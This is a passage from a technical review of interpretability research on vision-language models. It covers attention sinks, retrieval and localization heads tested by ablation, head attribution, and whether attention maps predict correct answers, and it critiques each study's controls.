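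What the sinks in all seven models had in common was the direction of their keys. The researchers subtracted the average key of all patches, k̄, and compared each patch's key with that of the strongest sink in the text:

cos(kⱼ − k̄, k_text sink − k̄)

In each of the seven models, a randomly chosen sink scored higher on this measure than a randomly chosen other patch at least 99% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then edited the keys on 20 images in the four models from the output comparison. Removing the shared direction from the sinks' keys reduced the sinks' share of the image attention to zero, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. When they gave eight random patches the text sink's key, those patches drew 91% to 97% of the image attention, so the key alone can turn any patch into a sink.

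The share of image attention that goes to sinks seems to depend more on the language model than on the image encoder. Sinks received 2% of the image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which have the same image encoder but different language models.

In Gemma-4, sinks can also have a large effect on the output. Most of its layers let a token attend only to a limited window of preceding tokens, so when the image is large, the question can't attend to the text sink. Some patches act as sinks instead, but their values have ordinary size. Their combined contribution was at least as large as the whole attention output, and removing it drastically changed the output's direction. A method that discards sinks because they contribute little in LLaVA would discard a major part of the computation in Gemma-4.

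### Moving attention from the sinks to the image

Since the sinks in LLaVA contribute so little, Kang and colleagues tried moving the attention these patches receive to other patches. They first selected heads that attend mainly to informative parts of the image. A head had to put at least 20% of its attention on the image, and a minimum share of that, 80% for general questions, had to go to patches that aren't sinks.

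In these heads, they took 60% of the attention on all sinks, including those in the text, and divided it among the non-sink patches in proportion to their existing weights. If Ω is the amount to be moved, the new weight of patch j is

α′ᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ + Ω · αᵢⱼ / Σₖ αᵢₖ

where the sum runs over the non-sink patches. Suppose a head gives 0.45 to text sinks, 0.05 to visual sinks, 0.30 to other patches and 0.20 to the rest of the text. Then Ω is 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30, and the other patches now get 0.60 in total. Each of them has twice its old weight, so their ranking stays the same.

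The gains were modest. On GQA, a benchmark of questions about objects and their relations, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 62.0 to 63.5 and Qwen2-VL-7B from 64.5 to 64.7. LLaVA-1.5-7B gained 3.7 points on VizWiz, but only 0.1 on VQAv2. Kang and colleagues chose their settings using a random tenth of the questions in some of the benchmarks, which may account for a little of the improvement.

Applying the method to all heads reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on POPE, MME and MM-Vet to 0.0 because the model could no longer produce usable responses. Many heads apparently need sinks to keep their output small, even though the content of the sinks hardly matters.

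The improvement is only weak evidence that visual sinks do harm. In the selected heads, at least 80% of the image attention already goes to other patches, so much of the extra weight probably comes from sinks in the text. The model may instead benefit from stronger attention to the image, though this doesn't seem to hold generally. When Zhang and colleagues moved attention from the sinks to the rest of the image in newer models, attention on the relevant object rose up to 2.6-fold, but accuracy stayed the same.

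Kang and colleagues' ablation is better evidence of what the model uses. The heads they selected, which are not the localization heads, attend mostly to non-sink patches. Blocking these heads' attention to the image lowered performance on POPE more than blocking it in random heads, while blocking it in all the other heads had little effect. This shows that the model's answers depend on the selected heads.

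### Do sinks describe the whole image?

Luo and colleagues dispute that all sinks are empty. They distinguish sinks that arise in the language model from those that LLaVA inherits from its image encoder. They identify inherited sinks by a vector norm above 100 in the encoder, and a typical image has three to five of them. In the language model, each inherited sink received 1.13% of the attention on average, compared with 1.27% for a sink that arose in the language model and 0.15% for an ordinary patch.

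The inherited sinks have their extreme values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263. Kang and colleagues looked only at dimensions 1415 and 2533, so their masking experiment provides little evidence about these patches.

Luo and colleagues first examined which words the language model produces from single visual tokens when the tokens can't exchange information with one another. For 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, the inherited sinks often yielded words for the main object, while other patches did so far less often. This suggests that the sinks contain a rough summary of the image, even when they lie in the background.

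The researchers then tested the model on 600 questions from several benchmarks, giving it either only the inherited sinks or only the other visual tokens. It did well with the sinks alone on questions about the overall content of simple images, but it did better without the sinks on questions about details in complex images. However, some general questions can be answered without the image, and this comparison doesn't show how well the model would have done with no image.

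Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, reached the opposite conclusion about the same model. They averaged the vectors of the inherited sinks in each of 1,000 images and found cosine similarities above 0.99 between images. When they removed both kinds of sink before the language model received them, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 52.8 over a range of benchmarks, compared with 52.7 without the change.

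Despite this similarity, the inherited sinks could contain information about the particular image alongside a much larger part that is always the same. Suppose two vectors share a component of length 10, and each also has a smaller component of length 1. If the smaller components are perpendicular to the shared component and to each other, the vectors' cosine similarity is 100/101, or just over 0.99, although the smaller components have nothing in common.

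Removing the sinks is a better test, but it tests a different claim. It shows that LLaVA-1.5-7B doesn't need them when it has all the other patches, which may supply the same information. Luo and colleagues tested what information the sinks provide when the other patches are missing. Both results could be right if the inherited sinks hold a summary that is usually redundant.

Fan and colleagues report that the language model largely ignores the inherited sinks, whereas Luo and colleagues measured about seven times as much attention on them as on ordinary patches. The two studies used different thresholds, with Fan and colleagues including patches with a norm above 75, but neither study shows whether this explains the discrepancy.

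### How to check an attention map for sinks

The simplest check is to keep the image and change the question. The two questions should be about different objects, because a patch relevant to both would also draw high attention both times. If a patch draws high attention for both "knife" and "cup", that attention is not evidence that the model has connected the patch with either word. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the questions in V* with a generic prompt, the set of sinks stayed much the same.

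The pull of these patches varies by layer. Song and Yoo (2026), in *SAGE*, compared the attention maps for several prompts about the same image and found that attention in the early and final layers concentrated on the same few regions each time. In the middle layers, it moved to the menu board when they asked for the price of an espresso and to the clock when they asked for the time. *VisiPruner* (2025) describes the same pattern. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the patch with the most attention was most often on the relevant object around the middle layers, and was never on it after the sinks became dominant. A map from a late layer can therefore miss an object that is visible in a map from an earlier one.

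Deleting the brightest patches from a map can remove the object it should show. In the three models with weak sinks, 25% to 86% of the patches above Zhang and colleagues' threshold lay on the relevant object. Editing the keys of suspected sinks works better. In the four models with strong sinks and no limited window, the brightest patch was never on the relevant object before the edit. After the edit, it was on the object in 72% of images for InternVL3.5-8B and 47% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but only 16% for Pixtral-12B, so a map can still point to the wrong place without its sinks.

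A map of which patches affect the output should show contributions instead of attention weights. This would darken the sinks in LLaVA but correctly leave those in Gemma-4 bright. A large contribution to one head may still have no effect on the answer, because later layers can fail to use it or cancel it. To find out whether a patch affects the answer, a researcher has to block it and compare the result with the result of blocking random patches, preferably the same random patches in every layer.

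## Retrieval heads: looking at the evidence and passing it on

In LLaVA, some of the patches with the highest attention weights hardly affect the answer. A head that attends to the right object could also have little effect on it. Kang and colleagues showed that localization heads attend to the object a phrase names, but not that the model needs these heads. In 2026, several groups tested such heads by removing them and checking whether the model still answered correctly.

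The idea comes from research on language models, where Wu and colleagues found that a few heads copy the answer, token by token, from a passage in a long text. They called these retrieval heads. Their criterion of copying doesn't work for images, because a photograph of a lighthouse doesn't contain the word "lighthouse" for a head to copy.

### Scoring heads by their attention to the evidence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, therefore scored heads by how much attention each one directs from the question to the evidence. They used MM-NIAH, a test that hides one relevant item, the needle, among up to 128,000 tokens of text and images. In its image retrieval task, the needle is a picture placed inside a larger image, and the model must match it to one of several candidate pictures.

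If q is the set of question tokens and E the set of tokens that make up the needle, the score of a head is

S = (1/|q|) Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ, with i in q and j in E

A head's score is the average share of attention that question tokens give to the needle. A head could score highly regardless of the question, for example because the needle contains an attention sink. So the researchers replaced the question with "N/A", recalculated the score and subtracted it from the original. A head that scores 0.30 with the question and 0.28 with "N/A" ends up with 0.02, and ranks below a head that scores 0.12 and 0.01, which ends up with 0.11.

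In each of six models, the researchers selected the 5% of heads with the highest scores, or 58 of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. Attention to the needle was concentrated in a few heads, with 4.4% to 10.2% of heads accounting for half of the total positive score, depending on the model and task.

### Removing 58 heads from Qwen3-VL-8B

To remove a head, Li and colleagues set all its attention weights to zero after the softmax, so that it copied nothing from any token. They did this both while the model processed the input and while it wrote the answer. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on image retrieval changed as follows:

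| Heads removed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.00 |
| 58 random heads | 35.70 |
| 58 random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads | 22.84 |
| 58 retrieval heads | 0.00 |

The retrieval heads clearly matter more than others, but removing random heads from the same layers still caused a 32-point drop, compared with 55 points for the retrieval heads. The remaining 23 points depend on which heads are removed within those layers. A comparison with heads from anywhere in the model would have put this figure at 36.

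The score of exactly zero also suggests that the intervention may have disrupted more than retrieval, since a model that had only lost the ability to find the needle could still occasionally pick the right candidate by luck. On MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long documents, the model sometimes repeated the same phrase until it reached the length limit. This happened in 1% of answers with the top 1% of image retrieval heads removed, 6% with the top 5% removed and 28% with the top 10% removed. The researchers chose to remove 5% partly for this reason.

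In a narrower intervention, they left the 58 heads in place but blocked them from attending to the needle when the model processed the question and answer. Image retrieval again fell to zero, and text retrieval fell from 100% to 20.62%. Since the heads could still process everything else, this is better evidence that the model needs the information they carry from the needle. However, the researchers list no control in which they block random heads from attending to the needle.

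The heads also matter outside the test that identified them. When the retrieval heads from all four MM-NIAH tasks were removed, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MMLongBench-Doc fell from 48.2 to 5.7. Removing random heads lowered it to 32.2. On one exam question, the altered model answered that there wasn't enough information, although the prompt included the necessary diagram.

### Heads that matter for writing a box

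*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on single images, using the RefCOCO phrases on which Kang and colleagues had evaluated localization heads. LLaVA-1.5 could hardly write the coordinates of a box, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes a correct box for 86.2% of the phrases, so researchers can now test whether particular heads are needed for the written answer.

To compare several ways of scoring heads, the researchers removed the 20 highest-scoring heads under each. They measured attention from either the prompt tokens or the tokens of the box the model writes. For each image, they either added up a head's attention inside the true box or recorded whether its most attended patch lay there. They then either averaged these scores over images or counted how often each head ranked near the top.

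The choice of tokens used to score the heads made the most difference. Removing 20 heads scored from the prompt lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 91.3% to 51.1%, while removing 20 scored from the written box lowered it to 20.4%. The researchers adopted the second score, summing the attention and then averaging over images, and call the top heads visual retrieval heads. They selected these heads on 200 examples, and leaving those examples out of the evaluation barely changed the results.

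| Model | Intact | 20 random heads removed | 5 visual retrieval heads removed | 10 removed | 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 86.1 | 79.3 | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 33.4 | 20.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 92.5 | 50.7 | 12.4 | 8.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 83.6 | 64.5 | 32.1 |

In all four models, removing visual retrieval heads lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of localization heads. Park, Choi and colleagues show this comparison only as curves in a chart. The test also favoured visual retrieval heads, which they had selected using the true boxes and the tokens that spell out the coordinates, whereas Kang and colleagues had selected localization heads using neither. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether localization heads help with answers that contain no coordinates.

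Visual retrieval heads do help with such answers. On VAW, which asks about attributes such as colour, removing 20 of them lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 63.8 to 40.5, while removing random heads instead left it at 63.7. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, removing the retrieval heads lowered the score from 71.5 to 61.7, while removing random heads made almost no difference.

When Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed on RefCOCO without these heads, it usually still wrote a well-formed box, but in the wrong place. General damage to the model would more likely have garbled the format as well. The random control is weak because the researchers don't report one drawn from the same layers as the removed heads. All 20 of those heads lie in layers 14 to 19 of 28, and the long-context experiment showed that a layer-matched control can change the results substantially.

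### Pointing at an image and writing about it

Both studies chose heads by their attention weights, which don't show what a head copies from the tokens it attends to. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to a photograph of a zebra, but its value matrix turns the tokens of every photograph into nearly the same vector. Later layers then can't use the head's output to distinguish the zebra from any other photograph. Measuring the size of the head's contribution wouldn't detect this problem, because a head can add a large vector that is the same for every image.

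In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured pointing and writing separately in two sizes each of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. They gave the models five or six photographs separated by unrelated text and asked, for example, which of four captions described the photograph with a zebra. All four captions mentioned a zebra, but only one photograph showed one, so the model had to find that photograph to choose the right caption.

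To measure pointing, the researchers added up each head's attention weights from the last mention of "zebra" in the prompt to each photograph. A head was right if the zebra photograph had the highest sum. The best head in each model was right in 87% to 92% of cases, while the median head was close to the 18% expected from guessing.

Head 10 of layer 21 ranked first in all four models. This agreement is less surprising because models of the same size from the two families use the same underlying language model. The same head ranked second among the visual retrieval heads that Park, Choi and colleagues found in Qwen3-VL-8B using single images and a different score.

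To measure writing, Park, Yu and colleagues took each head's output at the same word, before it enters the residual stream. For each head, they trained two small linear maps into a shared space, one for this output and one for the average of an image's visual tokens, using a contrastive loss like CLIP's to bring the output close to the right image. Among 1,200 candidates, the right image was the closest to the output in 47% to 60% of cases for the best head of each model and in 8% to 10% for the median head.

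Only 35 to 47 of the top 100 heads for pointing were also in the top 100 for writing, depending on the model. Two unrelated rankings of 1,152 heads would have about nine heads in common in their top 100s, so the two abilities are somewhat correlated. But among heads with pointing accuracy between 30% and 40%, writing accuracy was about four times as high at the 90th percentile as at the 10th.

Heads that write well without ranking high for pointing still use information from the right photograph. When the researchers recalculated these heads' outputs using only that photograph's tokens, writing accuracy in InternVL3.5-4B was 33.8%, compared with 33.1% for the full output. Leaving out those tokens lowered writing accuracy by 17.5 percentage points. These heads gave the photograph two to four times as much attention as random heads in the same layers, but ranking heads by attention alone would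 not have identified them.

### Removing the overlap and the two remainders

A trained map can recover information that later layers never use, so a high writing score doesn't show that the model relies on a head. Park, Yu and colleagues therefore removed heads while the models answered questions from Visual Haystacks. A typical question is whether the image with a sofa also contains a bottle, and the model may have to search up to 50 images to answer it.

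The researchers set the output of the chosen heads to zero instead of blocking the heads' view of the images. If a head gives 60% of its attention to images and 40% to text, blocking the images before the softmax shifts all of its attention to the text. The head then writes 2.5 times as much from the text tokens, which may hold image information that earlier layers put there. Setting the output to zero is a stricter test of whether the model needs the head, since nothing gets through, but it is less specific because it also removes anything else the head contributed. To limit this, the researchers zeroed the output only at the tokens from "sofa" to the end of the prompt.

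They divided the heads into those in the top 100 for both pointing and writing, those in the top 100 only for pointing, and those in the top 100 only for writing, then removed 5 to 30 heads from one group at a time. In the curves for the four main models, removing heads in both top 100s lowered accuracy most consistently. Removing heads in only the writing top 100 made about as little difference as removing random heads.

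The effect of removing heads that only pointed well varied by model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it was close to the effect of removing random heads. In InternVL3.5-8B, with at least five images and 25 or more heads removed, it was at least as large as the effect of removing heads in the overlap.

The researchers give exact figures for a fifth model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The last three columns show the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, from removing an equal number of random heads:

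| Images | Intact accuracy (%) | Heads removed | Overlap | Pointing only | Writing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.1 | 5 | −12.3 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 76.1 | 30 | −21.3 | −13.2 | −1.7 |
| 10 | 63.7 | 5 | −6.9 | −1.3 | +1.3 |
| 10 | 63.7 | 30 | −8.8 | −1.7 | +1.0 |

These are yes-or-no questions, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. With two images, removing 30 heads from the overlap eliminated most of the model's accuracy above that level.

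Park, Yu and colleagues conclude that the model depends mainly on heads that both point and write. But this group also contains the best pointers. In InternVL3.5-8B, the first five heads they removed from this group ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 for pointing, whereas the first five from the pointing-only group ranked 5, 6, 12, 13 and 15. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from better pointing. To isolate the effect of writing, they would have to compare heads that point equally well.

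A model can also give the wrong answer even when one of its heads usually attends to the right image. With ten images, head 10 of layer 21 in Qwen3-VL-8B attended most to the right one in 83.2% of cases, but the model answered only 67.6% of the questions correctly. The model may not have used the head's information, or it may have identified the right image but failed to detect the bottle in it.

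### Head attribution

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, did not select heads in advance. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph and, for each model, used 200 photographs whose object it had named correctly. Blocking the image information in one head at a time had little effect. In 80% of cases, no single head of LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score.

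They suspected that other heads were making up for the missing one. Suppose the right answer scores 1 with two heads present, 0.8 with either one alone, and 0 with neither. Removing one head lowers the score by only 0.2, although the two together are responsible for all of it.

Their method, head attribution, removes many different sets of heads and fits a linear regression to the results:

predicted score = b + Σₕ θₕ xₕ

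where xₕ is 1 if head h is intact and 0 if it is blocked, and θₕ is the head's estimated contribution. In the example with two heads, fitting all four combinations gives each head a contribution of 0.5. In the real models, the regression explained on average more than 77% of the variance in the score.

The heads' contributions did not correlate significantly with their attention weights on the image. In the LLaVA models, many heads in early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little to the answer. This is consistent with the studies of retrieval heads, because Kim and colleagues measured attention to the whole image, averaged over all text tokens. The retrieval studies measured attention to the relevant part of the image, which is a much better guide to which heads the model needs.

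It also matters which text token attends to the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, image information went directly to the last few tokens of the prompt, which mark the start of the model's reply. Hardly any reached the answer through the words of the question. Keeping the image information only at three of these last tokens preserved 97.7% of the score that the most important heads produced. An attention map drawn from "object" in the question can therefore highlight the right patches even though the answer depends on what other tokens copy from them. This would also fit the finding on RefCOCO that scores from the written box identify more important heads than scores from the prompt.

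### Information from background tokens

Kim and colleagues repeated the regression for the LLaVA models with visual tokens in place of heads. Most of the tokens that contributed to the answer lay on the main object, but many other tokens on the object contributed nothing. In the examples they show, a few tokens in the background also helped the model name the object.

The image encoder may have put this information there, as with the inherited sinks that Luo and colleagues studied. Kim and colleagues mention this kind of explanation but don't test it. They also asked for the main object, and a rough summary of the image may be enough to name that. A question about a small detail could depend much more on the patches that show it.

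Attention weights were a fairly good guide to how much visual tokens contributed, with a correlation of 0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. But many tokens with high weights contributed little, and some of these may be attention sinks.

### Backup heads and general damage

Removing a head that the model normally uses has little effect if other heads can do the same job. Such backup heads seem to be common. Kim and colleagues counted how many heads were enough to restore 80% of the answer's score when all others were blocked, and how many they had to block to bring the score below 20%. The second number was much larger, and the gap grew with model size.

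The results on RefCOCO look similar. Removing five visual retrieval heads from Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered its score by 7 points, and removing another five lowered it by 70. Perhaps the remaining heads could compensate until too few were left, although the heads ranked sixth to tenth may matter more. A researcher who removed only five heads could have concluded that the model hardly needs its visual retrieval heads.

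A large drop can also mislead, because setting a head's output to zero may put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Kim and colleagues therefore replaced the image's keys and values with average ones.

*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* reports that removing Magma-8B's own 20 visual retrieval heads lowered its accuracy on RefCOCO from 68.8% to 7.8%. Removing the 20 heads identified in another model with a Llama-3 language model lowered it to 0.0%. Park, Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the two models share the mechanism. But heads chosen for a different model are unlikely to matter more for locating objects in Magma than its own, so part of the drop may reflect general damage to the model.

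The heads that only write well could also be backups that matter only when the overlap is missing. Park, Yu and colleagues removed them while the overlap was intact, so their experiment doesn't rule this out. Researchers could test it by removing both groups together and comparing the result with removing the overlap alone. They would have to start with only a few heads from the overlap, because removing 30 already brings LLaVA-OneVision-7B close to guessing.

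## Attention maps set against right and wrong answers

Removing a head can show that a model needs it, but people usually look at an attention map to judge whether they can trust the model's answer. If the map for "Is there a cup?" has one bright spot on the cup, a "yes" seems safe. If the bright squares are scattered across the picture, the model seems to be guessing. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) call this way of reading maps the Attention-Confidence Assumption in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*. Testing it requires wrong answers as well as right ones, because a good-looking map is a good sign only if wrong answers tend to come with worse maps.

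### What an attention weight leaves out

Researchers debated whether attention maps explain a model's predictions for text before they did so for images. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights can lead a model to the same prediction, so its actual weights need not be the reason for its answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that this depends on what counts as an explanation. They also objected that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so a fair test has to consider the whole model instead of only swapping the weights. In their view, an attention map can be one plausible explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

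Another problem is that attention weights are never negative. Yibing Liu and colleagues reported in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) that parts of the input with high attention weights can lower a model's confidence in its answer. The weight determines how much a head copies from a patch, but whether this raises or lowers an answer's score depends on the copied vector.

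Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is the cup full?" and one head gives patch A a weight of 0.6 and patch B a weight of 0.3. Per unit of weight, patch A lowers the score of "yes" by 2 and patch B raises it by 5, so they change the score by −1.2 and +1.5. The attention map shows patch A twice as bright as patch B, even though patch A counts against the answer. Replacing attention weights with the norms of the contributions helps to identify sinks in LLaVA, but it doesn't show whether a patch raises or lowers the score, because norms, like attention weights, are never negative.

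### Map shape and correctness in three models

Mann and colleagues tested the Attention-Confidence Assumption on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, using a set of measurements they call the VLM Reliability Probe. In each layer, they averaged the attention weights on the image over all heads and all answer tokens, then rescaled the resulting map to sum to 1. They described the map's shape with two numbers.

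The first is the entropy over single patches. If mₛ is the share of patch s,

H = −Σₛ mₛ log mₛ

With 576 patches, H is 0 if one patch gets all the attention and ln 576, or about 6.36 nats, if all patches get the same amount. H differs from spatial entropy, which depends only on connected regions and which Kang and colleagues used to find localization heads. A map that spreads its attention evenly over one block of 100 patches has a spatial entropy of 0 but an H of ln 100, or about 4.61 nats.

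For the second number, the researchers marked the patches that hold the top 30% of the attention, counted the connected regions and subtracted 1, so a map with a single focus scores 0.

The test set of 3,090 questions combined 1,000 yes-or-no questions from a difficult part of POPE, 90 open-ended questions and 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations. The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of regions (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy (−0.047 to 0.024). Even with a correlation of −0.047, entropy would account for only about 0.2% of the variation in correctness.

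The shape of the attention map was no more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones on POPE alone, where every question asks whether an object is present. Mixing several kinds of question could have hidden a relationship between shape and correctness, because the best shape depends on the question. In one example, a picture shows three baseball players and the attention forms three separate regions, as it should for a question about their number, though LLaVA answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92. The second measure treats these three regions as less focused than a single region.

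For POPE, Mann and colleagues report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

| Predictor of a right answer on POPE | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the attention map | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
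| Probability the model gives its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

A hidden-state probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict from a token's residual stream vector whether the answer will be right.

The researchers also trained classifiers on the attention maps. One used 11 features, such as the entropy and number of regions in each layer, and was right 52% to 55% of the time, depending on the model. They describe this as near chance, which assumes there were about as many right answers as wrong ones.

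A larger network did better when it received the complete maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA instead of a summary of their shape. On POPE it reached an AUROC of 0.725. Attention maps therefore contain some information about correctness, but a person looking at a heatmap is unlikely to see it. The score may understate how much information the maps contain, because the network had 32 × 576 = 18,432 inputs and only 1,000 POPE questions for both training and testing.

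### How far to trust the hidden-state probe

The gap between 0.725 and 0.956 suggests that the residual stream is better than attention for warning of errors. But both figures come from one model on one benchmark. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, PaliGemma's confidence in its answer reached an AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.795 for the probe.

The figure of 0.956 is also hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. A linear probe on LLaVA's last layer reached only 0.620, less than the attention network. Yet the researchers recommend starting with layer 31, the last layer when counting from 0, to build such a probe. They don't explain the difference.

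A trained probe can also succeed without detecting anything about the image. If most of a model's errors on POPE are false "yes" answers, a probe that only detects an upcoming "yes" would predict errors better than chance. The same problem applies to the network trained on attention maps. Testing a probe separately on "yes" and "no" answers would rule this out.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two correlations on the same number of questions. The papers share a lead author, a method and a code repository, so they describe one study, and the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Most of the numbers agree, but for PaliGemma on the 90 open-ended questions, the hidden-state probe's AUROC is 0.834 in one paper and 0.738 in the other.

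### Shape is not location

The near-zero correlations concern whether a map is compact, not whether it is in the right place. Maps often have one of these properties without the other, as happened when Kang and colleagues selected heads by low entropy alone.

Averaging over all heads weakens the test further, because attention sinks can dominate the average and obscure the localization heads. The averaged map would then have a similar shape for right and wrong answers. The result is good evidence against trusting the usual averaged heatmap, but it provides little evidence about localization heads.

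Mann and colleagues selected the heads that contributed most directly to the output. The best combination of attention features then explained 0.8% of the variation in correctness for LLaVA, 0.7% for Qwen2-VL and 8% for PaliGemma. The last figure corresponds to a weak correlation of about 0.28. However, a head can contribute a lot to the output without being one whose attention locates objects.

In one example, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. It concentrated its attention on the dog but answered "no", although the dog was wearing a red collar. The attention map's entropy was among the lowest 15%. In about 15% of the LLaVA errors on POPE that the researchers examined, the map also formed one compact region on the relevant object.

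These cases show that a map can be in the right place when the answer is wrong. To decide whether location predicts correctness, we also need to know how often the map is in the right place when the answer is right. If this were true of 60% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, the maps would still be useful for predicting correctness. POPE is poorly suited to this comparison because many of its questions are about objects that aren't in the picture, so the map has no right place to be.

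### The right region with the wrong answer

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared where attention fell for right and wrong answers. They used VisualCoT, a dataset in which people have marked the part of each image that contains the evidence for the answer. In each layer, they compared the average attention on patches inside and outside this region.

In the deeper layers, patches containing the evidence received more attention than other patches, whether or not the model answered correctly. The researchers found this in several model families and concluded that models often detect the evidence but fail to use it.

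Liu and colleagues' finding rules out the idea that the model always attends to the wrong place when its answer is wrong. Where it attends could still help predict errors. Suppose the evidence gets four times as much attention per patch as the rest of the image when the answer is right, and three times as much when it is wrong. The size of that difference would then help predict whether an answer is right, even though the evidence gets more attention in both cases. Liu and colleagues chart the curves for right and wrong answers, but don't calculate how well the gap between them would separate right answers from wrong ones.

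Attention weights also aren't enough to show that a model is "seeing" part of an image. A head may put most of its weight on a line of small print that the image encoder failed to resolve. Researchers can only determine whether the visual tokens there contain the information by examining the tokens themselves.

Liu and colleagues also measured how well attention locates the evidence. They again used the AUROC, but here it is the probability that a patch with evidence gets more attention than a patch without, shown as a percentage:

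| Attention map | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the layers | 68.2 | 59.4 | 56.5 |
| Second half of the layers | 78.0 | 79.5 | 65.9 |
| All layers | 75.9 | 68.5 | 59.5 |
| Selected layers, after removing isolated bright patches | 83.6 | 85.2 | 80.0 |

For the last row, they used about 100 annotated examples to find the 10% of layers that best located the evidence. They averaged over all heads in each layer, as Kang and colleagues had done when they got a noisy map. Both results can be true because the AUROC depends on the ranking of all patches, so a few sinks hardly affect it. If 20 of 576 patches show the object and rank above everything except five sinks, the AUROC is 551/556, or 99.1%, even though none of the five brightest patches shows the object.

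To test whether models could make better use of the evidence, the researchers darkened the parts of the image that received little attention in the selected layers and asked the question again. Across eight models and four benchmarks, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 5.7 percentage points on average. Simply telling the models to look at the evidence made almost no difference.

The largest improvement was in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, from 38.5% to 49.6%. But for technical reasons, the researchers used attention from Qwen2.5-VL to darken the images for the LLaVA and InternVL models, so those improvements show that another model's attention can help, not that the model's own attention was on the evidence. Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma3, which used their own attention, gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points. Their gains are better evidence that some errors occur after a model has located what it needs. All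 four benchmarks require reading text in images, such as receipts and documents, so the result may not apply to questions about objects.

### Influential patches outside the object

If a patch's brightness in an attention map is a poor guide to the answer, researchers can instead look for the patches that influence the output and check where they lie. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) does this with causal tracing, which restores parts of a damaged computation one at a time.

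In CLIP, they first recorded the similarity between an image and a phrase. They then added noise to the image, which lowered the similarity. In a third run, they kept the noisy image but replaced the vector of one token in one layer of the image encoder with its value from the clean run. The influence of that token is the share of the lost similarity that this restores:

Γ = (s_patched − s_noisy) / (s_clean − s_noisy)

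If the similarity is 0.30 for the clean image, 0.20 for the noisy one and 0.25 after the replacement, Γ is 0.5.

The researchers compared Γ with the intersection over union (IoU) between the token's patch and the box around the object that the phrase describes. Across 100 examples, the correlation was 0.062. When they repeated the procedure in larger models, including LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and DeepSeek-VL, and damaged the images in two ways, the correlations were between −0.02 and 0.09. Some tokens had a large influence but didn't overlap with the object at all.

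IoU is an awkward measure for this purpose because it depends on the size of the box. A patch completely inside a box the size of 20 patches has an IoU of only 1/20, or 0.05. Kumar S and colleagues cite a token with a Γ of 0.718 and an IoU of 0.049 as an example of influence without overlap, but a patch entirely inside a box slightly larger than 20 patches would have the same IoU. A patch in the middle of a large object scores almost the same as one in the background, which can push the correlation towards zero when examples with small and large boxes are mixed. Recording the share of each patch that lies inside the box would avoid this.

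The tokens with no overlap are a stronger finding. The image encoder may have put information about the object in them, as with the helpful background tokens that Kim and colleagues found in LLaVA. Kumar S and colleagues call their evidence from the larger models preliminary. It also doesn't involve attention weights, so it shows a limit of reading any map, not just an attention map, as a picture of where information came from.

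### Masking the regions that a map selects

A more direct test of an attention map is to hide the parts of the image it highlights. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 points in PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is necessary for the answer, even though the map's shape doesn't predict whether the answer is correct.

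However, they report no control with a random 30% of the patches masked, and no result for Qwen2-VL. Hiding almost a third of a picture could lower scores by several points no matter which patches are hidden. The drop shows that the models need the image, but not that they need the attended patches more than others.

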